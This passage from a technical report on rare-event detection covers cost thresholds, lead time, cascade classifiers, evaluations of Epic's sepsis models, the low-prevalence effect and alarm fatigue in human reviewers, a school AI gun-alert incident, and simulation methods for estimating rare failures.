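A high cost per miss offsets rarity. For the invented detector, with the best threshold for each cost:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | False alarms a day | Recall | Cost saved compared with the trivial policy |
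|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 33% | 25% |
| 100 | 8 | 73% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 87% | 81% |
| 10,000 | about 330 | 95% | 92% |
| 100,000 | about 1,440 | 99% | 97% |

This detector does far better than Drummond and Holte's examples because its scores for events and non-events overlap much less. Even so, it removes only a quarter of the harm from errors if a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

Drummond and Holte concluded that learning algorithms can do little about rare events that do little harm if missed, and that catching rare, harmful ones means accepting many false alarms. Their argument is strong where scores overlap throughout, but weaker where some events score higher than any negative. When they used two partly overlapping uniform distributions, which fit the second case, the reduction stayed the same at every imbalance. They left readers to judge how often real problems look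 like that.

They also doubted that a small reduction is usually worthwhile, even for a company with very large costs, since the company has to judge its effort as a percentage of the total. That seems too pessimistic about software. A 5% cut in fraud losses of $100 million saves $5 million, which easily covers the cost of a $1 million detector.

For a detector that already runs at a fixed threshold, the comparison needs only two divisions. The detector beats both never acting and always acting if:

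false alarms / events caught < cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm < true negatives / misses

The hypothetical detector has a lower limit of about 111 and an upper limit of about a million, so it is worth running under almost any plausible costs.

### Alarms that come too late

In practice, an alarm that comes too late for anyone to act is a miss, although it has counted as a success so far in this report. An operator therefore needs to know recall in time, the share of events that the detector flags while someone can still act. The lead time is the interval between an alarm and the event it predicts.

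Predictions tend to be more accurate when they are made closer to the event, but they then leave less time to act. Do and colleagues ran sepsis models on 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin, and the results improved under every method of evaluation as the prediction window got shorter. With a six-hour window, the AUROC was 0.67 when they counted every hourly prediction before onset and 0.61 when they took a single prediction six hours before it. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the predictions were made. In an earlier competition, the PhysioNet/CinC Challenge of 2019, the scoring rewarded early alarms and penalised those that were late, false or much too early.

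Checking uses up lead time as well. If a Brazilian bank has 30 minutes to check a held Pix transfer and its only analyst needs five minutes per alarm, any transfer with six or more alarms ahead of it in the queue will go through before the analyst finishes checking it. This can happen in a busy hour even if the daily workload is light, so the bank has to staff for the peaks or raise the threshold during them.

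Some operators reduce false alarms by waiting for confirmation, for instance acting only if the detector flags the same case again an hour later. Suppose this removes nine in ten of the invented detector's false alarms, leaving ten a day, and that of every 100 events the detector flags 90 at first and 84 again an hour later. If it is by then too late to act on a quarter of those 84, only 63 confirmed alarms come in time. Raising the threshold until false alarms fall to the same ten a day would catch 74 of the 100 events, with no delay. Waiting would be the better choice only if the extra hour made it too late to act on fewer than about one event in nine.

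### Cascades

A model good enough to find rare events may also need too much computing power to run on every case. A cascade first checks every case with a filter that needs little computing power, then passes only the suspicious ones to the better model.

Suppose the invented detector costs one cent per case, or $1,000 a day. A filter that costs a hundredth as much can check every case for $10 a day. If the filter sends 2% of the cases to the detector, including 95% of the events, the detector examines 2,000 cases for $20, and the total daily cost drops from $1,000 to $30.

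The costlier model can't detect the 5% of events that the filter drops, however good it is. If the detector would have missed all of those events anyway, overall recall stays at 90%. If it would have caught them all, recall falls to 85%. Lowering the detector's threshold can recover some of this loss, but recall can never exceed 95%. The filter's threshold should therefore be low. A filter that passed 10% of cases and 99% of events would bring the cost to $110 a day, still about a ninth of the original.

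Testing only the cases that reach the detector would not reveal the events that the filter wrongly rejects. Auditors have to include some of the filter's rejects in their random checks, where they would be looking for one event among nearly two million cases. Adversaries also have an easier target, since they need to fool only the filter, which uses less computing than the detector.

AI companies use cascades to screen conversations with their chatbots for misuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which lightweight classifiers check all traffic and escalate suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more computation. Anthropic reports that this takes many times less computation than running a heavier classifier on everything, and that the system refuses well under 1% of real traffic. Since nearly all of that traffic is harmless, the refusal rate is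 close to a false-positive rate.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals face these limits when detecting sepsis, because staff have little time to check alarms and patients need treatment quickly. Epic Systems, a US health-record software company, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression that recalculates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alarm.

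*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by researchers at the University of Michigan, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations there between December 2018 and October 2019. Their threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. The published figures give these counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
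| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model raised alarms in 18% of hospitalisations, yet it missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%, so staff who examined each flagged patient once would examine about eight for each one with sepsis. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021), clinicians who responded every time the score passed 6 would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

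By Drummond and Holte's test, using the model at this threshold is better than both examining every patient and examining none only if a missed case is between 7.3 and 17.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Many doctors would put the ratio much higher for a disease this deadly. Examining every patient would then have been the better policy, if the hospital had enough staff.

Clinicians were also finding sepsis cases without the model, which that calculation does not take into account. The alarms could have helped most with patients whose treatment was late. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, or one in every 38 patients it flagged.

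Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients. It said a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses, and that each health system had to choose its own. Epic also argued that, in real use, the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

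A threshold set too low can explain the false alarms but not the misses, since a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of sepsis cases. The researchers measured an AUROC of 0.63, and no threshold works well at that level. If scores for patients with and without sepsis follow normal curves of equal spread, catching 90% of the sepsis cases would have meant flagging about 79% of the other patients.

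Epic later responded to a study that found its alarms less timely than those of other scoring systems. It told Becker's Hospital Review that the study had used a threshold several points higher than most Epic customers use, and that a lower one would give earlier alarms. Both replies are correct about thresholds, but a hospital can't raise the threshold to spare its staff and also lower it to get earlier alarms. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median lead time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments, and a recall of 14.7% within six hours.

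### The definition of sepsis and clinicians' suspicions

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, well above Michigan's 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh explains the gap. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the onset by a clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It also removed the scores of patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had intervened.

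Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. The definition matters because a model trained on the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them, learns to predict what clinicians will do and gets no examples of the cases they overlook.

Other Michigan researchers then examined how much the model depended on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes their test on 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, little better than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before anyone ordered a blood culture.

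The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs, such as tests and treatments, show that a clinician is already considering sepsis. Any predictor would probably do worse on earlier data, when patients show fewer signs of illness, so these inputs probably don't explain the whole drop from 0.87. But at 0.53, the model could add almost nothing to what clinicians already knew.

### The second version of the model

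Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system trains it further on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. Of these, 7,401 met the Sepsis-3 criteria, which combine a suspected infection with signs of failing organs. Wong and colleagues chose each site's threshold to give a recall of 60%, so that figure is not a result.

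| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis among cases tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that gives 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median lead time before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
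| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Recall if those count as misses | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version beat the first version at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14% at 60% recall. The new version also depends less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

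Each hospital has to choose its own threshold score. A threshold of 37 gave 60% recall at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to reach the same recall. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. Oregon had the highest precision despite its lower AUROC, because sepsis was more than three times as common there as at MetroHealth.

The last two rows concern time. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. Leaving them out makes sense in a test of the model's predictions, but a hospital gets no usable warning for these patients, so to the hospital they are misses. Counting them lowers recall from 60% to between 42% and 54%.

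If staff respond to every score above the threshold, they still have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours reduces the number of alarms but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

By Drummond and Holte's test, the new version at Michigan beats both trivial policies if a miss is about 7 to 48 times as bad as a false alarm. At MetroHealth the range is about 4 to 130. Both ranges are much wider than the first version's range of 7 to 17, although the studies defined sepsis differently.

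Staff in these hospitals could see the alarms, which may have led them to order the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the results, but they point out that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch and that all four systems had already been using alarms from the first version.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the second version silently at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals in Massachusetts. Over 198,494 visits and stays, a threshold chosen to balance recall against false alarms gave 82% recall and 11% precision. It flagged 21% of all patients, with a median lead time of 3.4 hours.

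They also compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Share with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, used in research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1, used to report hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, used by the CDC | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Changing only the definition of sepsis changes the model's AUROC by 0.09, so people who disagree about whether a model reaches 0.85 or 0.90 may be using different definitions. The AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but the AUPRC is lower than under Sepsis-3, at least partly because SEP-1 yields fewer than half as many cases.

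Dutta and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they used only predictions from before treatment. For Sepsis-3, leaving out scores from after a blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC, but leaving out those from after a lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. That filter also raised the AUPRC to 0.38, which suggests that it changed the mix of patients and makes the result hard to interpret. The drop in AUROC is still a reason for caution about the claim that the new version's performance does not depend on clinicians' suspicions.

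They also used decision-curve analysis, which, like Drummond and Holte's test, compares a model with treating everyone and treating nobody. The model was beneficial only at low probability thresholds, which are appropriate when a false alarm does little harm. Its precision did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

Recall may be lower than these studies suggest because, as Wong and colleagues note, their method could count sepsis only in patients who eventually had cultures and antibiotics.

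### Epic's later replies and the effect on patients

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model averaged an AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies covered first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model had passed independent validation at four health systems in 2026, referring to the study by Wong and colleagues.

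Epic's reply is fair on AUROC. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, and Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92. But Wong and colleagues also found low precision and a heavy alarm burden, which Epic's statement does not mention. The older results are also still relevant, because by Epic's count more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

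Epic also offers a model for children, in whom sepsis is much rarer. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test on 166,943 emergency visits in New York, of which 189, or 0.11%, involved sepsis. The model identified 36% of the cases, and 3% of its alarms were correct. With sepsis this rare, a model that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9% of the children it didn't flag. The figure for Epic's model was 99%, which TechTarget counts in the model's favour. Epic objected that the researchers had used different criteria for sepsis, and pointed to a hospital system in Atlanta where children with sepsis received fluids faster after the model was introduced.

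It is uncertain whether the alarms save lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study in adults, which found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alarms based on Epic's model. They warn that the study identified cases by billing codes, and that greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases to the later group. For children, *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), probably the study Epic was referring to, found that the first fluids came 16.7 minutes sooner and the first antibiotics about ten minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days among children with sepsis fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but the difference was not statistically significant.

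## How human reviewers handle rare alarms

A sepsis alarm helps a patient only if a doctor or nurse acts on it, and many other detectors also leave the final decision to a person. When a reviewer has to confirm each alarm, an event leads to a response only if the detector flags it and the reviewer then accepts the alarm:

combined recall = detector's recall × share of true alarms that the reviewer accepts

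The combined false-positive rate is likewise the detector's rate multiplied by the share of false alarms the reviewer accepts. Suppose the reviewer accepts 95% of the invented detector's true alarms and 1% of its false ones. Combined recall is then 85.5%, false alarms that lead to a response fall from 100 a day to one, and precision rises from 0.9% to 46%. Review can make a detector with very low precision usable, but it can't raise recall, because the reviewer never sees the events the detector missed.

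### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated it with a task loosely modelled on airport baggage screening, in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when about 1% did. In 2007 the same group used realistic X-ray images of luggage, and the miss rate rose from 20% at 50% prevalence to 46% at 2% prevalence.

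About 0.9% of the hypothetical detector's alarms are real, which is close to the lowest prevalence in the 2005 experiment. If reviewers missed 30% of the true alarms, combined recall would fall from 90% to 63%. Of every 100 events, the detector would miss 10 and the reviewers would miss another 27.

One proposed cause of these misses is a shifted criterion, meaning that people demand more evidence before they report a target. This is often sensible, because an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a weapon when weapons are rare, but it is harmful when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Another proposed cause is early quitting, meaning that people stop searching sooner after hundreds of harmless images. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, describes evidence for both: when targets are rare, people report fewer of them, answer "absent"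 faster and look at fewer objects.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed a simpler explanation. They suspected that people often notice the target but have already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. Twenty volunteers searched 1,400 displays each, and half of them could press another key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the share of targets missed:

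| Share of displays with a target | No correction allowed | Correction allowed, first answers | Correction allowed, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When volunteers could press a key to correct their answers, they missed no more targets at 2% prevalence than at 10%. They used the key almost entirely to correct misses, and false alarms stayed below 1%. The groups were small, and each person saw only 20 targets at the lowest prevalence, but the drop in the miss rate from 27% to 10% is large.

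Hasty answers explain only some misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched displays of 24 letters for a T or an O. Each target letter appeared in a tenth of the displays. The students missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those cases they had never looked directly at the target. A correction key doesn't help much if the person hasn't seen the target. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took less than three seconds per display on average, while Becker's students took about seven seconds to decide that a display had no target, so habit may matter more in fast, easy searches.

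### Screeners and radiologists

Training doesn't remove the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people who had just qualified to check luggage. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners examined five sets of X-rays, with weapons common in the fourth set and rare in the others. They did better on the fourth set and kept the improvement in the fifth. Practice might explain part of that lasting improvement, since the screeners had already examined three sets before the one with many weapons.

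*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the best test in a real workplace. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital, raising the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each inserted case was read by one radiologist, and none reported noticing that it was a test. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours.

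The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory session. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The miss rates differed even though the images carried marks from computer-aided detection software.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment and that their answers would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues argue that lower motivation in the laboratory should have led to more misses there, but people may search harder when they know they are being tested. The 30% figure has a wide exact confidence interval, from about 18% to 45%. The figure may also be too high for ordinary screening, because some of the inserted cancers came from mammograms that an earlier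 radiologist had read as negative.

A shifted criterion probably explains only part of the difference. If radiologists' impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, a shift that raised misses from 12% to 30% would have cut false positives from 27% to about 10%. The false positive rate in the clinic was 20%, so the radiologists seem to have become both worse at telling cancers from normal tissue and more reluctant to report them. With only 50 normal mammograms, the data barely rule out a shifted criterion as the whole explanation.

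The rarity of each type of target may matter too. In a smartphone game that imitates baggage screening, players had to spot 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. If reviewers of alarms behave similarly, they will most often reject true alarms about unusual events, which detectors already tend to flag less often.

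### From a search task to a queue of alarms

The laboratory figure of 30% may not apply to people who check alarms. Wolfe's volunteers had to find a small object in a cluttered image, but a detector often marks the suspicious spot. Reviewers can also gather more information. A security analyst who spends five minutes on an alarm can read further logs, and a bank can phone the customer. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their results carried over to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. They considered airport screening, at three to five seconds a bag, somewhat closer to their experiment.

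An experiment by Gillies and Kosovicheva, described by Becker and colleagues, is closer to the reviewer's task. People first picked the item that looked most like the target, roughly as a detector does, and then decided whether it was the target, as a reviewer does with an alarm. An earlier study had eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking only for the most similar item, but in this experiment the effect returned in the yes-or-no decision. Pointing reviewers to the right place may therefore not be enough to make them accept a true alarm.

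The hypothetical detector still helps its reviewers, because if they searched all the cases themselves, they would see events far less often than any of these volunteers saw targets. For people reviewing alarms, 30% is plausible as a warning figure, but each operator has to measure its own, for example by planting known events.

### Alarm fatigue and automation bias

Long experience with a detector can change how people treat its alarms. Alarm fatigue occurs when people receive so many alarms, most of them false, that they pay less attention to them and trust them less. They respond more slowly, dismiss alarms after a glance or ignore them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

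For reviewers who see only alarms, these tendencies push errors in opposite directions. A tired reviewer rejects more alarms of both kinds, and an overly trusting one accepts more of both. Here are three invented reviewers of the detector's output over 100 days, which contains 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones:

| Reviewer | True alarms accepted | False alarms accepted | Combined recall | Precision after review |
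|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95%, about 86 | 1%, 100 | 86% | 46% |
| Fatigued | 70%, 63 | 0.2%, 20 | 63% | 76% |
| Overly trusting | 99%, about 89 | 20%, 2,000 | 89% | 4% |

The fatigued reviewer has the highest precision, so a manager who looks only at confirmed alarms would see few mistakes. The 27 real events this reviewer rejected are recorded as false alarms.

Automation bias can lower recall when people also review cases the detector did not flag. A radiologist may look less carefully at a mammogram that the software marks as normal.

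*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a clear demonstration of automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

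| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the suggestions did not come from a real AI system, and 38 of the 50 were right. Fewer than one in 100 of the invented detector's alarms are right, and people who see a hundred false alarms a day have little reason to trust the next one. Alarm fatigue is therefore probably a greater danger than automation bias for most rare-event detectors. Automation bias should matter more as precision improves, or where a detector is nearly always right about the cases it leaves unflagged.

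Few experiments test people working with AI at a realistic prevalence, mainly because they take so much work. To see how reviewers handle 50 of the invented detector's true alarms, researchers would have to show them about 5,600 alarms, which would take 467 hours to check. Evans and colleagues noted that a laboratory test of mammogram reading at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal cases, and that adding many cancer cases to a clinic would make it stop seeming like a real clinic to its staff. The MASAI trial, in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, had a realistic prevalence. Sensitivity was higher with AI, which suggests that any automation bias did not outweigh the software's benefits, but the trial doesn't show how often radiologists wrongly rejected or accepted the software's marks.

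### Reducing missed alarms

Becker and colleagues list several failed remedies for the low-prevalence effect: showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, splitting the search into two halves, and making them wait before answering. Planting known targets among the real cases has worked better. Airports in many countries do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that it was fake.

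In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students each searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained the target. They found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback. This held whether the added trials came in one block, with targets in half of them, or were scattered one at a time among the others, with a target in every one. Among 32 students whose eye movements the researchers tracked, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. These students looked sooner at items that resembled the most frequently planted targets, but they did not inspect more items before giving up.

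That also explains the method's main weakness. In another experiment, every planted target was of one kind, and detection of the other kind did not improve. If an operator plants only common attacks, reviewers may not get better at recognising unusual ones.

Planting events also adds to the time spent checking. The scattered targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% among the invented detector's alarms, the operator would have to plant about 32 events a day, which would add nearly three hours of checking. If misses then fell by the same proportion as in the eye-tracking experiment, combined recall would rise from 63% to 69%. Planting fewer might also help, but the experiments don't show how much. The method may also increase false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*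 reports that in earlier work by Wolfe's group, bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both detection and false alarms.

Operators can also raise the prevalence by putting the most suspicious alarms in a separate group. If scores follow the normal curves assumed earlier, the invented detector's 20 or so highest-scoring alarms each day contain 80 of every 100 events, and about one in 26 of these alarms is real. The other 80 alarms contain ten of every 100 events, and about one in 800 is real. Interpolating between Wolfe's figures suggests that reviewers would miss about 22% of the true alarms in the first group. Even if they missed half of those in the second, combined recall would be about 67% instead of 63%. The gain is small, but the method adds no work. However, reviewers may stop taking the second group seriously, because someone who checks only those alarms would see a real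 one about every ten days.

A second reader can help more, depending on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose that each misses 30% of true alarms, independently of the other. If either can confirm an alarm, together they miss only 9%, and combined recall is 82%. If both must confirm it, they accept only 49%, and combined recall is 44%. In practice, readers tend to miss the same difficult cases. If the second reader overlooks half of the true alarms that the first rejects, the 82% drops to about 77%. Experiments have given mixed results on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect, as Becker and colleagues note. A second reader clearly adds work, however, because they have to check every alarm that the first rejects, which for the invented detector is nearly all of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity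 over double screening, so it is not an obvious replacement for the second reader.

Fleck and Mitroff's correction key takes almost no effort to add. A reviewer who rejects an alarm and then has doubts should be able to reopen it, and software can hold each rejection for a minute before it takes effect. This will help most where people decide within seconds.

### The Kenwood High School alarm

A reviewer's decision also has to reach everyone who might act on the alarm. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software, which the Antioch school had also used, flagged a 16-year-old student with a bag of Doritos crisps as possibly carrying a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland.

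The first human check failed. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company's personnel verified it and forwarded it within seconds, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The second check worked. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
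| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Police drew their guns on the student, who was with teammates, and found no weapon. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the alarm's cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline and the students' lawsuit place it before the police arrived.

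The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found after AI tool said student had a gun* reports the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, and not to the crisp packet alone. The investigation found no racial bias in the alert, but the student's grandfather disputes this. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the picture, and the inspector general noted that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but investigators could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance records.

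Since 2023 the system had sent staff thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. That is similar to the invented detector's precision. When nearly every alert is cancelled, even rare mistakes by recipients add up. If each of 15 recipients wrongly acted on one cancelled alert in 10,000, 2,000 cancelled alerts would produce about three incidents like the one at Kenwood.

Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, their complaint alleges that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, that the three officials recognised the object as a bag of crisps, that the principal later sent the school's police officer a screenshot without acknowledging the cancellation, and that officers handcuffed all four students. No court has ruled on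 these claims. If the 90% figure is correct, it would be a poor guide to the chance of a real gun, because so few of the system's alerts needed police, and it might have encouraged automation bias in anyone who saw it.

### Training and the authority to cancel

The inspector general recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and sending alerts through Omnilert's app instead of by text message, so that everyone sees them in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. Training should help, since the principal did not know that the safety office had already cleared the alert. Fewer recipients and a clearer display would probably help more, because they don't depend on someone remembering a procedure during a frightening moment.

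Omnilert told TMZ that once staff cancel an alert, it needs to stay cancelled (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). That rule would have prevented the police response at Kenwood, but it would also make every wrong cancellation final. If officials cancelled an alert on a real gun, a principal who looked again couldn't reverse the decision, even though the principal might be the last person able to catch the mistake.

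A better rule would let other recipients challenge a cancellation, but only by contacting the people who made it. The district now tells administrators with concerns to speak directly to its head of school safety or its head of schools. This works only if someone answers whenever the cameras are running. According to the inspector general's report, the principal tried to contact safety staff that evening but noticed the cancellation only after also speaking to the police.

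## Testing with simulated and planted events

Real events happen too rarely to quickly test a detector or the people who review its alarms. Testers can instead simulate events or plant them in a live system. Because they know which events they created, they can record every one that is missed. But they can test only for the kinds of events they know to create.

### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest way to use a simulator is to run it many times under realistic conditions and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, then n runs contain n × p failures on average, and chance typically moves the count by the square root of that number. The typical error as a share of the true value, called the relative standard error, is therefore:

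relative standard error ≈ 1 / √(n × p)

Estimating a failure's probability p from simulation with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures, which takes 100/p runs on average. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, that is 100 million runs, or more than three years at one run a second. Even then, a 95% confidence interval would extend about 20% to either side of the estimate.

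The invented detector's misses are about this rare, at one per million cases. A tester simulating ordinary traffic would need 100 million cases, or 1,000 days' worth, to see about 100 misses. By the zero-miss rule, three million runs without a failure would show that the probability of failure is below one in a million, but not how far below.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, which auditors can use to look for missed events, also works in a simulator. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are, then gives each failure a lower weight to compensate. Let f(x) be the true probability of a run x, and g(x) its probability in the altered simulator. Then:

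estimated failure probability = (sum of f(x) / g(x) over the runs that fail) / n

Suppose that a pedestrian steps in front of a car in one run in 10,000, and that the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those runs. The probability of a collision is then one in a million. A tester changes the simulator so that a pedestrian steps out in half of the runs, but leaves the car's software alone. Each collision gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there are about 100 collisions, which gives:

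100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001

The relative standard error is about 10%, the same as for 100 million plain runs.

Now suppose the car also never brakes for a white trailer lying across the road. Such a trailer appears in two runs in a million, always without a pedestrian, which brings the true failure probability to three in a million. The tester didn't think of trailers, and the altered simulator produces them only half as often because half of its runs now contain a pedestrian. The chance that 20,000 runs include a trailer is about 2%.

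In 98% of such tests, the estimate is about one in a million, a third of the true value, yet its calculated error is still 10%. In the remaining 2%, a single trailer collision has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The estimate is correct when averaged over many tests, but a tester usually runs only one. Even the average is wrong if the simulator contains no trailers.

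### Multilevel splitting

To use importance sampling, a tester has to know which conditions lead to failure. Multilevel splitting needs only a score for how close each run came to failing. It reaches a rare failure through a chain of less rare steps:

p = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × ... × P(failure, given the last step)

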